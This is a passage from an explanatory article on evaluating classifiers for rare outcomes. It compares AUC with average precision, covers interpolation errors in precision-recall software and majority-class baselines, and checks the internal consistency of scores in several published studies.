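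Their simulations are more informative. They created two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and a starting AUC of about 0.85, then improved the ranking step by step. In one version, they corrected one mistake at a time, choosing the highest-scoring mistake to simulate optimizing for average precision and a random one to simulate optimizing for AUC. In the other, they tried several small random reshufflings at each step and kept the one with the best overall value of the metric being optimized. Optimizing for AUC improved both groups together. Optimizing for average precision favoured the 5% group in both versions, and in the reshuffling version the AUC of the 1% group fell. But each group in that version had only 100 cases, so the 1% group had about one positive.

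They also trained models on four real data sets, covering income, reoffending, bar exam results and deaths in intensive care, and compared groups by sex and race. They tested whether models with high overall average precision had a larger AUC advantage for the higher-prevalence group than models with high overall AUC. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. The effect was mild but grew as the prevalences diverged, with a rank correlation of 0.905 across eight comparisons. None of the outcomes was rare. The lowest prevalence in any group was 9.3%, and at least 77% of every group in the bar exam data passed. These results therefore support the fairness concern but don't show how large the effect would be for an outcome that affects 1 person in 1,000.

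#### Where the claim came from

McDermott and colleagues used a language model to help search more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called the area under the precision-recall curve better than AUC for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The most common misattribution was to Davis and Goadrich, whom 144 papers cited for it. Davis and Goadrich preferred precision-recall curves for highly skewed data, but they did not claim that the area under the curve was a better measure than AUC. Readers can focus on the part of a curve that matters to them, but the area combines all parts with fixed weights.

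### How far the reply reaches

The reply refutes the general claim because rarity alone does not determine which ranking mistakes matter most. In the comparison of models C and D, the prevalence is the same whether a user can check five cases or 15, but the mistakes that matter most differ.

McDermott and colleagues still recommend average precision when false alarms are much worse than misses and fairness between groups is not at stake, as when choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests. They also do not object to reporting both average precision and AUC.

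The advice to use AUC when nobody knows how the model will be used is debatable, because counting all ranking mistakes equally is also a choice about what matters. Swapping an adjacent positive and negative case halfway down a list of 10,000 affects AUC as much as the same swap at the top, although few users looking for a rare outcome will get that far. Rare outcomes often go together with limited capacity to follow up on flagged cases, which probably explains much of the appeal of precision-recall measures.

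They also recommend AUC for early cancer screening, where missing a case can cause serious harm and the important mistakes involve low-scoring positives. Average precision gives these mistakes little weight, but AUC averages over false positive rates that no screening programme would accept. The RARE25 organizers avoided both problems by comparing precision at 90% recall, the level they needed.

McDermott and colleagues also argue that high AUC values are no reason to reject AUC for comparing models, since only the differences between models matter. That is correct for choosing a model, but a hospital deciding whether to use the chosen model still needs to know how many of its alarms will be false.

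Current practice is divided. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) selects its classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve because many abnormalities are rare. McDermott and colleagues criticize this reasoning. *OOD-RL-Bench* uses AUC as its main measure and the area under the precision-recall curve as a secondary one.

Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026), in *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification*, reject both AUC and the precision-recall area. For problems such as money laundering, they want the highest recall that keeps the share of alarms that are false below a set limit. Their proposed measure averages that recall over all limits from 0 to 1. Over this full range, it equals the precision-recall area as they define it, because both measure the same region of the plot, one in horizontal slices and the other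 in vertical ones. They also propose a partial version that covers only low limits, which differs from the precision-recall area and fits their purpose better.

### Wolff-Parkinson-White detection

*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (Altman, 2026) reports both measures for a very rare outcome. Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome is a heart condition present from birth. It can cause dangerous rhythms, and doctors often miss its pattern on an electrocardiogram. Altman combined two public collections totaling 66,951 recordings, of which 142 showed the pattern. The final test used 6,713 recordings not used in development, including 14 positives.

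| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.950 | 0.89 to 1.00 |
| Average precision | 0.595 | 0.346 to 0.854 |

At its chosen threshold, the detector found 8 of the 14 positives with 3 false alarms, a recall of 0.571 and a precision of 0.727. Its average precision of 0.595 is about 285 times the prevalence of 0.0021, though it may look mediocre next to an AUC of 0.950. When Altman shuffled the labels and rebuilt the component models, their average precision fell to 0.002 or 0.003, close to the prevalence.

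The two measures depend largely on different patients. An AUC of 0.950 means that about 4,700 of the 93,786 pairs were in the wrong order. The eight positives above the threshold can account for at most 24 of these, since only three negatives scored above it. The rest must come from the six missed positives, which had an average of nearly 800 negatives ranked above each. Average precision comes mostly from the eight positives that the detector found. A researcher who wants experts to confirm likely cases cheaply, one of the uses Altman proposes, can use average precision, but the good ranking at the top would not help a patient whose recording is among the six misses.

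Altman selected models mainly by average precision, which can rank them differently from AUC. On a validation set with 13 positives, a logistic regression had the highest AUC of three models, 0.976, but the lowest average precision, 0.164. Boosted decision trees had an average precision of 0.407. The small number of positives may partly explain the disagreement between the measures. In cross-validation with 115 positives, the logistic regression scored below a random forest on both.

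Average precision is harder to compare between hospitals because it depends on how common the outcome is. One of Altman's models, trained on the German collection, had an average precision of 0.693 there and 0.445 on the Chinese one, where the pattern was half as common. Divided by prevalence, the score instead rises from 216 to 278 times chance. That ratio is not a fair comparison either, because its maximum is about 311 in the German data and about 625 in the Chinese. AUC fell from 0.994 to 0.963, so the share of misordered pairs rose from 0.6% to 3.7%. The model did rank the Chinese recordings less well, but the drop in average precision alone could not have shown this.

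### Why two programs can give different areas

A test set gives a finite number of points on the precision-recall curve, so software needs a rule for filling the gaps between them. Average precision uses steps. The trapezoidal method joins neighbouring points with straight lines, which is correct for a ROC curve but not for a precision-recall curve.

Davis and Goadrich explain the difference with counts. Suppose one threshold gives 5 true and 5 false alarms, and the next gives 10 true and 30 false. Between them, each extra true alarm comes with five false ones, so at 8 true alarms there would be 20 false ones, a precision of 0.286. A straight line between the two precisions, 0.50 and 0.25, gives 0.35 at that point. The line runs above the actual curve because precision falls quickly at first and then levels off.

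The error can be large when the points are far apart. In another of their examples, with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, the only point between the ends of the curve had a recall of 0.02 and a precision of 1. Correct interpolation gave an area of 0.031, while straight lines gave 0.50.

Such gaps arise when many cases share a score. The extreme case is a model that outputs only yes or no. The 10,000-case model from earlier sections had a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.139. If we replace its scores with its yes-or-no flags, average precision is 0.11, but joining the points with straight lines, starting from a precision of 1 at zero recall, gives 0.47. For models C and D, which have no ties, straight lines give 0.536 and 0.089, which are lower than the average precisions of 0.548 and 0.133.

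Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, tested ten tools that they estimate researchers had used in more than 3,000 published studies. For one classifier that identified a type of immune cell, the tools gave six different AUPRC values, from 0.416 to 0.684. The classifier gave only yes-or-no answers, which made it especially prone to such disagreement. Average precision generally gave the lowest values, and joining the curve's points with straight lines generally gave the highest. Most of the tools agreed on AUC.

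Besides ties, the causes included tools that always started the curve at a precision of 1, even if the top-ranked cases were negative, and tools that left out part of the curve. PerfMeas, a package for the statistical language R, ranked tied cases by their order in the input file, so sorting the file differently could change the result. Chen and colleagues examined versions available in August 2023, and developers may have fixed some of these faults since.

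The choice of tool can also decide which model wins. Chen and colleagues recalculated the results of a contest in which 13 teams predicted a complication of pregnancy. One team came first under three of the calculations, tenth under four and last under seven. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to avoid straight-line interpolation and to report the tool, its version and the method it used. The method needs to be reported because one tool may offer several. Scikit-learn, for example, offers both average precision and the straight-line calculation.

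## What a model that ignores its inputs scores

The majority-class baseline is a dummy model that ignores its inputs and always predicts the more common class. For a rare outcome, it flags no cases. Developers score it on the same test data as their real models to see what score the class sizes alone can produce. *ProtModernBERT* (2026), a paper on an AI model of proteins, reports this baseline beside its main results. Its dummy model predicts the most frequent label in the training data for every test example.

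### The baseline at 1% prevalence

In the 10,000-case example from earlier sections, 100 cases are positive. The baseline misses all 100 and correctly leaves the other 9,900 unflagged.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9,900 / 10,000 | 0.99 |
| Recall | 0 / 100 | 0 |
| Specificity | 9,900 / 9,900 | 1 |
| Precision | 0 / 0 | undefined |
| AUC | (½ × 990,000) / 990,000 | 0.5 |
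| Average precision | (1 − 0) × 0.01 | 0.01 |

Precision is undefined because the baseline flags no cases, although software often prints 0. AUC is 0.5 because every case gets the same score, so all 990,000 pairs of a positive and a negative are ties, and each tie counts as half. Average precision is 0.01 because, with a single shared score, the only threshold that adds recall is the one that flags every case. Recall rises from 0 to 1 there, at a precision of 0.01.

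AUC and average precision don't depend on which score all the cases share. By default, scikit-learn's *DummyClassifier* sets every case's probability of being positive to the prevalence in the training data, here 0.01. Another setting gives every case a probability of 0.

A model that gives every case the same score has an AUC of 0.5. A threshold above that score flags nobody, and any lower threshold flags everyone, so the ROC curve has two points, and the straight line between them has half the plot's area beneath it. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) also proves that a constant score has an AUC of exactly ½. Machine Learning Mastery's programming tutorial *What Is the Naive Classifier for Each Imbalanced Classification Metric?* incorrectly calls the curve invalid because it is only a point, and advises readers to ignore its AUC.

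Trained models can produce the same flags as the baseline. *Data Presentation Over Architecture* (2026) tested four standard models on two data sets to predict which loan applicants would default. All four had accuracies of 87% to 92% on both data sets, but on one data set, three of the models flagged nobody at their default thresholds. Those three therefore had the same accuracy as the baseline on that data set, though their AUC could still have been well above 0.5.

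### Other dummies and the floor for each measure

A dummy model can also flag every case, flag each case with 50% probability, or flag each case with a probability equal to the prevalence. The table gives each strategy's expected scores at 1% prevalence.

| Dummy | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nobody | 0.99 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Flags everyone | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0198 |
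| Fair coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0196 |
| Flags 1% at random | 0.9802 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

All four have an expected AUC of 0.5 and an average precision of about 0.01. The first dummy's precision is undefined, but its F1 is 0 if calculated directly from the counts as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The other values follow from formulas that van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, derived for a dummy that flags a random share of the cases. If that share is θ and the prevalence is p, the expected scores are:

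recall = false positive rate = θ

precision = p

accuracy = θp + (1 − θ)(1 − p)

F1 = 2pθ / (p + θ).

Suppose a model ignores its inputs and flags each case with probability θ. When positives are the minority, accuracy falls as θ rises, so it is highest when the model flags nobody, while F1 rises with θ and is highest when the model flags everyone. Precision is the same for every θ above zero.

Van de Bijl and colleagues set the floor for each measure at the best expected score that any θ can achieve. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the test cases are in random order, no other way of flagging cases without looking at their inputs has a better expected score. Without that condition, a fixed list of guesses could match the answers perfectly by luck.

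| Measure | Dummy to use | Floor | At 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Flags nobody | 1 − p | 0.99 |
| F1 | Flags everyone | 2p / (1 + p) | 0.0198 |
| Precision | Flags everyone | p | 0.01 |
| Geometric mean of recall and specificity | Fair coin | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| AUC | Any constant score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average precision | Any constant score | p | 0.01 |

Recall has no useful baseline because a model that flags everyone has a recall of 1. It needs to be reported with the false positive rate or precision.

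The F1 of a model that ignores its inputs also depends on which version of F1 a paper reports. *ProtModernBERT* uses macro-averaged F1, the mean of the F1 scores for each class. At 1% prevalence, a model that flags nobody has an F1 of 0 for the positives and 0.995 for the negatives, so its macro-averaged F1 is 0.497. A reader who expected the ordinary F1 could mistake that for a respectable result.

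Two similar precision-recall areas can be very different distances above the score of a model that ignores its inputs. Wittlinger, Wiest and colleagues (2025), in *How machine learning on real world clinical data improves adverse event recording*, used a model to search hospital records for complications of endoscopic procedures. Its precision-recall area was 0.69 for perforation and 0.64 for bleeding. Of the 500 test cases, 37 involved a perforation and 134 involved bleeding, so a model that ignores its inputs would score 0.07 for perforation and 0.27 for bleeding. The actual model's score was about two-thirds of the way from that baseline to a perfect score for perforation, but only half of the way for bleeding.

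### Scores below the floor

Van de Bijl and colleagues consider it a major warning sign if a model scores below their baseline on any of these measures, even one its developers did not train it to optimize. This is too strict for accuracy, because the model in the 10,000-case example scores below the accuracy baseline yet finds 80 of the 100 positives.

A low F1 may only reflect the choice of threshold. Van de Bijl and colleagues tested five standard models on data from 303 people, some with heart disease, and found that two had a lower F1 than a dummy model that flags everyone. They recommend reconsidering such models. But the models used default settings and the test set had only about 30 people, so a different threshold or different test patients might have changed the result.

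A model can be informative even when its accuracy is below the floor, as in *Forecasting stress transitions using ecological momentary assessment data and machine learning* (Van der Linden, Burychka and colleagues, 2026). The study used phone surveys to predict whether people with normal stress would report elevated stress at the next survey. About 19% of the cases were positive.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | AUC |
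|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts normal stress | 81% | 0.00 | printed as 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Guesses at random at the prevalence | 69% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 74% | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.70 |

XGBoost was seven points less accurate than the majority-class baseline, but it caught 38% of the rises in stress, and its alarms were right nearly twice as often as random ones. The 95% confidence interval for its AUC was 0.67 to 0.71, so its performance is unlikely to be luck. Accuracy doesn't show whether an app should send people advice when two alarms in three are false.

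A precision below the prevalence is more worrying than a low accuracy, because it means the flagged cases were less likely to be positive than the unflagged ones. This can happen by chance when there are only a few flagged cases.

The choice of threshold cannot explain an AUC of 0.5, which means the model shows no overall ability to rank positives above negatives. Reversing the order of the scores would turn an AUC of 0.3 into 0.7, so an AUC far below 0.5 on a large test set suggests that the scores contain information but tend to rank negatives above positives.

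### The baseline as a control

A developer can check an evaluation by running the majority-class baseline through the same data split and scoring code as the real models, because the baseline's correct accuracy is known in advance. If 1% of the test cases are expected to be positive, the baseline should score 0.99. An accuracy of 0.95 would mean that the test set contains five times as many positives as expected, and an accuracy of 0.01 would suggest that the code has swapped the classes.

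Scoring models that ignore their inputs reveals an error in how the Machine Learning Mastery tutorial calculates precision-recall area. The tutorial scored five such models on 10,000 artificial cases with 1% positives, using ten-fold cross-validation. The model that always predicts the majority class had the expected accuracy of 0.990 and AUC of 0.500, but its precision-recall area was 0.505 instead of 0.01. The code had drawn a straight line from a precision of 1 at zero recall to 0.01 at full recall, and the area under that line is 0.505.

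The tutorial instead concludes that constant models are unsuitable for this measure and recommends a dummy model that predicts positives at random at the prevalence rate, which scored 0.015. That score is close to the correct value of 0.01 only by coincidence. Each fold had just 10 positives among 1,000 cases, so the straight-line method gives about 0.005 when the random guesses hit no positives and about 0.10 when they hit one, and a mixture of such folds averages roughly 0.015. Using average precision instead of the straight-line method would have given the baseline its correct score.

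Constant scores are also a more precise control for AUC than random guesses. The random dummy in the tutorial had a mean AUC of 0.506 with a standard deviation of 0.020, which is enough variation to hide a small error. A constant score should give exactly 0.5 on any single test set that contains both classes. The choice of cross-validation method can still distort the result. Under leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests one case at a time, the baseline can get an AUC of 0.

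Readers can use the known values to check published figures. Van de Bijl and colleagues write that the F1 floor for a bank-marketing data set with 11.7% positives is about 0.629. Their formula and their table both give 0.209, and the table lists 0.629 as the floor for the heart-disease data.

The stress study has a less obvious discrepancy. Its logistic regression has an accuracy of 82%, one point above the baseline, but a precision of only 0.30. A model whose positive predictions are mostly wrong cannot be more accurate than the baseline on the same cases. The regression's other figures fit a prevalence of about 15% rather than 19%, so they may come from a different set of cases.

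An evaluation can still be faulty when the baseline gets the correct result. The baseline ignores its inputs, so its score doesn't rise if they accidentally reveal the answer. Its AUC also stays at 0.5 if the code treats high scores as negative, an error that would turn a real model's AUC of 0.8 into 0.2.

### Deaths after valve replacement

*Predicting in-hospital mortality after transcatheter aortic valve replacement using administrative data* (Alhwiti, Aldrugh and Megahed, 2023) compared its models with a dummy that always predicted survival. The data came from a US hospital database and covered 54,739 procedures to implant a new aortic valve through a catheter. In 1,113 of them (2.03%), the patient died before leaving hospital. The researchers trained fifteen kinds of model on 80% of the records, using only information from before the procedure, and tested the best five on the other 10,948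 records, which included 228 deaths.

The table gives the results with all inputs. The study does not list accuracy, so the last column is calculated from recall and specificity.

| Model | AUC | Recall | Specificity | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | printed as 0 | 0 | 0.979 |
| Logistic regression | 0.817 | 0.715 | 0.771 | 0.063 | 0.116 | 0.770 |
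| LightGBM | 0.825 | 0.803 | 0.677 | 0.052 | 0.097 | 0.680 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.824 | 0.627 | 0.810 | 0.064 | 0.116 | 0.806 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.816 | 0.702 | 0.785 | 0.065 | 0.120 | 0.783 |
| CatBoost | 0.814 | 0.654 | 0.795 | 0.066 | 0.120 | 0.792 |

The dummy's accuracy is at least 17 percentage points higher than any real model's, and the model with the best AUC, LightGBM, has the worst accuracy. The training method probably explains much of this gap. The researchers repeated records of patients who had died until deaths made up half of the training data, which pushes a model towards flagging more people.

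The logistic regression, which the researchers recommend, flagged about 2,600 of the 10,948 patients. About 6.2% of the flagged patients died, compared with 0.8% of the others. The dummy cannot separate patients by risk. But about 15 in 16 of the regression's flags were false alarms, so a flag is better read as a sign of raised risk than as a prediction of death.

The dummy is too weak a baseline for precision and F1 because it scores zero on both, so any model with even one true positive beats it. A dummy that flagged everyone would have had a precision of 0.021 and an F1 of 0.041, about a third of the logistic regression's scores. Alhwiti and colleagues note that a dummy that flagged people at random, at a rate equal to the prevalence, would have scored about 2%, although they mistakenly call this the survival rate.

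In a second test, they trained the models on procedures from 2012 to 2018 and tested them on 13,982 from 2019, when 1.3% of patients died. The logistic regression's precision fell from 0.063 to 0.049, but the floor fell proportionally more, from 0.021 to 0.013, so precision went from 3.0 to 3.9 times the floor. The higher ratio isn't evidence of a better model, because AUC fell slightly, from 0.817 to 0.808. The model also flagged 16% of patients instead of 24%, and its recall fell from 0.715 to 0.619.

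## Reading the three numbers together

Recall depends on the threshold, precision depends on both the threshold and the prevalence, and AUC depends on neither. Scores that seem to contradict each other may therefore have a simple explanation, and a reader can often guess it by looking at all three together.

| Scores | Usual explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| High AUC, recall near 0 | The threshold is above almost every positive | Lower the threshold and recalculate recall |
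| High AUC and recall, low precision | The outcome is rare | Calculate the false positive rate |
| Equal AUC, different recall | The rankings are similar but the thresholds differ | Compare recall at the same false positive rate |
| High precision, low recall | The threshold is cautious | Count the flagged cases |
| AUC outside the limits set by recall and specificity | One of the figures is wrong | Recalculate AUC from the scores |

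### High AUC with almost no recall

In *Ultrasound–Clinical Machine Learning Models for Differentiating Early Cervical Cancer from Myoma*, Yin and Lv (2026) compared eleven models for telling early cervical cancer from cervical myoma, a benign growth. Cancer, the positive class, was not rare, since 84 of the 144 patients had it. On the training data, Extra Trees, a model that combines many randomized decision trees, had an AUC of 0.997 but a recall of 0 and a specificity of 1. It classified no patient as having cancer, so its accuracy of 0.443 was the share of training patients with a myoma.

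The published rates are consistent with a training set of 64 cancers and 51 myomas, which gives 3,264 pairs of one cancer and one myoma. At an AUC of 0.997, the model ranks about ten of those pairs in the wrong order. If the threshold were low enough to flag two myomas, any missed cancer would rank below both and add two wrong pairs, so the model could have missed at most five of the 64 cancers.

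A high threshold explains the zero recall, but it is not clear why it was so high. On the validation data, the same model flagged 19 of 20 cancers and none of the nine myomas. Models usually score the positives they were trained on at least as high as new ones, so a single threshold is very unlikely to flag none of the 64 training cancers but nearly all of the new ones. Either the threshold differed between the two data sets or the training result is wrong. One possible cause is code that picked the first point on the ROC curve, where the threshold is above every score and recall is always 0.

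Eight of the eleven models show a milder version of this pattern on the validation data. Each had an AUC of 1.000 but missed one of the 20 cancers. An AUC of 1 means that every cancer scored above every myoma, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught the missed cancer without a false alarm.

### High AUC and recall with low precision

Low precision can mean that the outcome is rare or that the model flags too many negatives. The false positive rate distinguishes between these explanations, and readers can calculate it from recall, precision and prevalence even if a paper leaves it out.

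Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, use the same counts as the 10,000-case example from earlier sections, where recall is 0.80 and precision is 0.139. At that precision, there are (1 − 0.139) / 0.139, or about 6.2, false alarms for each true one. True alarms make up recall × prevalence of all cases. Multiplying that share by 6.2 gives the share of all cases that are false alarms, and dividing by the share of negatives gives the false positive rate:

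false positive rate = recall × (prevalence / (1 − prevalence)) × ((1 − precision) / precision).

At a prevalence of 1%, the false positive rate is 0.05, so the model flags only 5% of negatives and the low precision comes from rarity. If 10% of cases were positive, the same recall and precision would imply a false positive rate of 0.55. The model would then flag more than half of the negatives, and rarity would be a poor explanation for the low precision.

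Readers can also use the formula to check published results. For the sepsis model at MetroHealth, a recall of 0.60, a precision of 0.20 and a sepsis rate of 1.8% give a false positive rate of 0.044, which agrees with the published 0.04.

### Equal AUC with different recall

In *The relevance of lead prioritization*, the study of sales leads, the ridge classifier and linear discriminant analysis both had an AUC of 0.9598. But the ridge classifier had a recall of 0.1759 and a precision of 0.9605, while linear discriminant analysis had a recall of 0.4913 and a precision of 0.8217.

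Both models are linear, so they score a lead by multiplying each feature by a weight, then adding up the results and a constant. Treder (2018), in *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces*, shows that discriminant analysis and ordinary least-squares regression on the class labels give the same weights, apart from a scaling factor. Neither the scaling nor the constant changes the order of the leads, so the two methods have the same AUC. Ridge regression also shrinks the weights a little, but with more than 10,000 training leads, the usual amount of shrinkage should barely affect the order.

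The constant does affect which leads a model flags. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.RidgeClassifier*, the ridge classifier recodes the two classes as −1 and 1, fits a regression, and flags a lead if the prediction is above 0. When 11.84% of leads are positive, the recoded labels average about −0.76, and so do the predictions. A lead must therefore score about 0.76 above the average to be flagged, and many good leads don't score that high.

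In the version of discriminant analysis Treder describes, the cut-off is midway between the average scores of the two classes, and it matches the regression's cut-off only if the classes are equally large. Scikit-learn's version starts from that midpoint and raises the cut-off when positives are rare, but not as far as the ridge classifier does. If the scores in each class followed bell curves of equal width, with the study's AUC and prevalence, the cut-off would be about 2.0 standard deviations above the average negative score for discriminant analysis and 2.7 for ridge, giving recalls of 0.66 and 0.40. The actual recalls are lower, so the real scores do not follow such curves, but discriminant analysis still has the higher recall.

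Out of 10,000 leads, discriminant analysis would find 582 good ones with about 126 false alarms, while the ridge classifier would find 208 with about 9. About three in four of the extra leads that discriminant analysis flags are good. A sales team with time for 700 calls should therefore prefer discriminant analysis, but it could get nearly the same list by lowering the ridge classifier's threshold.

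Two models with the same AUC can rank cases differently, as models C and D did earlier. In this study, gradient boosting and AdaBoost, another method that combines many simple models, both had an AUC of 0.9891, but they may not rank cases in the same order. Comparing two models' recall at the same false positive rate shows whether a difference between them comes only from their thresholds.

A model with a weaker ranking can also have higher recall at default thresholds. In the lead-scoring study, naive Bayes, a simple probability model, had an AUC of 0.936 and a recall of 0.22. K-nearest neighbours, which classifies a lead by the most similar past leads, had an AUC of 0.931 and a recall of 0.65. A developer who chose between them on recall would mostly be comparing their thresholds.

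### High precision with low recall

The ridge classifier's precision of 0.96 was the highest of the fifteen models, although seven of the others had a higher AUC and recall above 0.9. Its precision was high because it flagged only the leads with the strongest scores, about 2% of the total.

The precision is also uncertain because the ridge classifier flags so few leads. The researchers divided their 11,620 training leads into ten folds of about 1,162 each. The classifier would flag about 25 leads in each fold, one of them wrongly. A second false alarm would lower precision in that fold from 0.96 to about 0.92.

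A high threshold makes sense if following up an alarm is expensive and missing a case does little harm. Baygin and colleagues show how it can do worse when missed cases matter more. They chose several thresholds on one set of invented data and applied them to another set of 2,000 cases, 10% of them positive. The threshold with the best F1 had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.78. A lower threshold, chosen to catch at least 95% of positives, had a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.95. If one missed case is as bad as 20 false alarms, the first threshold's errors are equivalent to 473.5 false alarms per 1,000 cases, compared with 274 for the second.

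### The limits that one threshold puts on AUC

One threshold does not determine AUC, but it fixes the order of some pairs. Every flagged positive scores above every unflagged negative, so these pairs are certainly in the right order. They make up recall × specificity of all pairs. Every unflagged positive scores below every flagged negative, so these pairs are certainly in the wrong order. They make up (1 − recall) × (1 − specificity) of all pairs. The threshold leaves the order of the remaining pairs open, so

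recall × specificity ≤ AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − recall) × (1 − specificity).

In the 10,000-case example, 9,900 of the 990,000 pairs are certainly ranked incorrectly and another 227,700 could be ranked correctly or incorrectly, so the AUC lies between 0.76 and 0.99. Sameni gives another example, in which a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.75 allow any AUC from 0.60 to 0.95.

The limits on AUC are close together when recall and specificity are both high. For gradient boosting in the lead-scoring study, they are 0.946 and 0.999, and the published AUC of 0.989 lies between them. For the ridge classifier, they are 0.18 and 0.999, so they rule out very little. A model that flags nobody has limits of 0 and 1, so its zero recall is compatible with any AUC. But a published AUC of 0 is below the lower limit if the model has at least one true positive and one true negative.

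Stein's *General bounds on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* proves that the limits can be tighter for "well-behaved" ROC curves, including curves that never become steeper from left to right. A curve like this lies on or above the straight lines from the model's operating point to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the plot. Its AUC is therefore at least the average of recall and specificity, which raises the lower limit in the 10,000-case example from 0.76 to 0.875.

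Rearranging the upper limit shows how much recall a published AUC guarantees at a given false positive rate:

recall ≥ 1 − (1 − AUC) / false positive rate.

An AUC of 0.9598 guarantees a recall of at least 0.60 at a false positive rate of 10%, and at least 0.80 at 20%. Accepting more false alarms would therefore have raised the ridge classifier's low recall. Below a false positive rate of about 4%, however, this AUC does not guarantee any recall above zero.

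This limitation is serious when positives are very rare. In the earlier example with 0.1% prevalence, a precision of 0.5 required a false positive rate of 0.0008. Only an AUC above 0.9992 would guarantee any recall at this false positive rate. Many models with a lower AUC would still find some positives at that rate, but readers could not tell this from the AUC alone.

### Checking the lead-scoring table

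Accuracy is an average of recall and specificity, weighted by the size of each class:

accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × specificity.

A reader can therefore calculate the false positive rate from recall, precision and prevalence, and subtract it from 1 to get specificity. Recall, specificity and prevalence together give the accuracy, which the reader can compare with the reported figure.

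The lead-scoring study gives the prevalence of 11.84% in a table of outliers, because a standard test for extreme values counted every "yes" in a yes-or-no column as an outlier. The dummy model's accuracy of 0.8816 confirms the figure, since it equals 1 − 0.1184.

The table compares the printed accuracy of five models with the accuracy calculated from their other scores. The support vector machine is another linear model.

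| Model | Recall | Precision | False positive rate, calculated | Accuracy, calculated | Accuracy, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge classifier | 0.1759 | 0.9605 | 0.0010 | 0.9016 | 0.9015 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.4913 | 0.8217 | 0.0143 | 0.9271 | 0.9271 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.2188 | 0.7149 | 0.0117 | 0.8972 | 0.8971 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 0.2149 | 0.7149 | 0.0115 | 0.8969 | 0.8816 |
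| Support vector machine | 0.6671 | 0.8331 | 0.0179 | 0.9448 | 0.9332 |

Ten of the fourteen real models match their printed accuracy to within 0.0001, including the first three in the table. Two others are off by about 0.001. Only quadratic discriminant analysis and the support vector machine are off by more than 0.01.

These gaps do not prove a figure is wrong, because the printed scores are probably averages over ten folds. If every fold has the same share of positives, the accuracy formula still holds for the averages, but the formula for the false positive rate does not, because it uses precision, and each fold divides its true alarms by a different number of flags. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) gives a five-fold example in which the average precision is 0.761, but the precision calculated from the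 total counts is 0.747. Calculating accuracy from the fold averages gives 0.835, while the true accuracy is 0.829. For quadratic discriminant analysis, a single fold in which the model flagged far too many leads could explain most of the gap.

F1 provides a stricter check. The average F1 across folds can never exceed the F1 calculated from average precision and average recall, and differences between folds can only lower it. For example, suppose precision and recall are 1 and 0.2 in one fold, and 0.2 and 1 in another. Both average 0.6, which would give an F1 of 0.6, but the F1 in each fold is only 0.33.

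The scores for two models in the study break this rule. For the support vector machine, the highest possible average F1 is 0.741, but the printed value is 0.8331. For quadratic discriminant analysis, the maximum is 0.3305 and the printed value is 0.3314, a difference too large to come from rounding. If all the scores are averages over the same folds, each of these rows contains at least one wrong figure.

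Copying errors are a likely cause. The support vector machine's F1 equals its precision, which is in the neighbouring column. Quadratic discriminant analysis has the same accuracy as the dummy model in the row below and the same precision as naive Bayes in the row above. The table cannot show which of these figures is wrong.

The scores for linear discriminant analysis pass the accuracy check but contain another error. The reported Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between flags and true labels beyond chance, is 0.5769. The reported Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between flags and labels, is 0.5679. Kappa cannot exceed this correlation for a model that does better than chance, and the other scores imply a correlation of about 0.60. None of this changes the study's main result, because the scores for gradient boosting, its best model, pass all these checks.

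### Testing whether reported scores are possible

Fazekas and Kovács turned such checks into a systematic test of whether any confusion matrix could have produced all of a paper's reported scores. For a single test set with known numbers of positives and negatives, the test tries each possible number of true positives and calculates which numbers of true negatives would fit each score, allowing for rounding. If no pair of whole numbers fits every score, the results are impossible under the stated conditions.

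The test can detect small errors. In one example, a test set has 1,000 positives and 6,000 negatives, and the reported scores are an accuracy of 0.6801, an F1 of 0.4004 and a negative predictive value (the share of unflagged cases that are negative) of 0.9401. Only two confusion matrices fit these scores, both with 743 true positives. If the reported accuracy were 0.6811 instead, none would fit.

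Averages over folds need a different method, because each fold has its own confusion matrix. Fazekas and Kovács use integer programming, which finds whole numbers that satisfy several conditions. If a paper doesn't describe its folds, they check every way of distributing the positives among the folds. *mlscorecheck* (2023) describes the Python package that runs these tests.

#### Predicting premature birth

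Fazekas and Kovács applied their method to a data set of electrical recordings from the womb, used to predict premature birth. It contains 38 positives and 262 negatives. Several papers had reported almost perfect predictions, including one with an accuracy of 0.9447, a recall of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733 in five-fold cross-validation. They tried all 918 ways of distributing the positives among the folds and found none that could produce these scores.

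The paper had raised the number of positives to 244 by adding artificial ones, and the scores were possible with that number. The researchers had therefore probably added the artificial cases before dividing the data into folds. Test folds would then contain artificial cases that closely resemble cases in the training data, which makes prediction look much easier than it is. Another team had already reached the same conclusion about 11 papers by rebuilding the papers' models, which took far more work.

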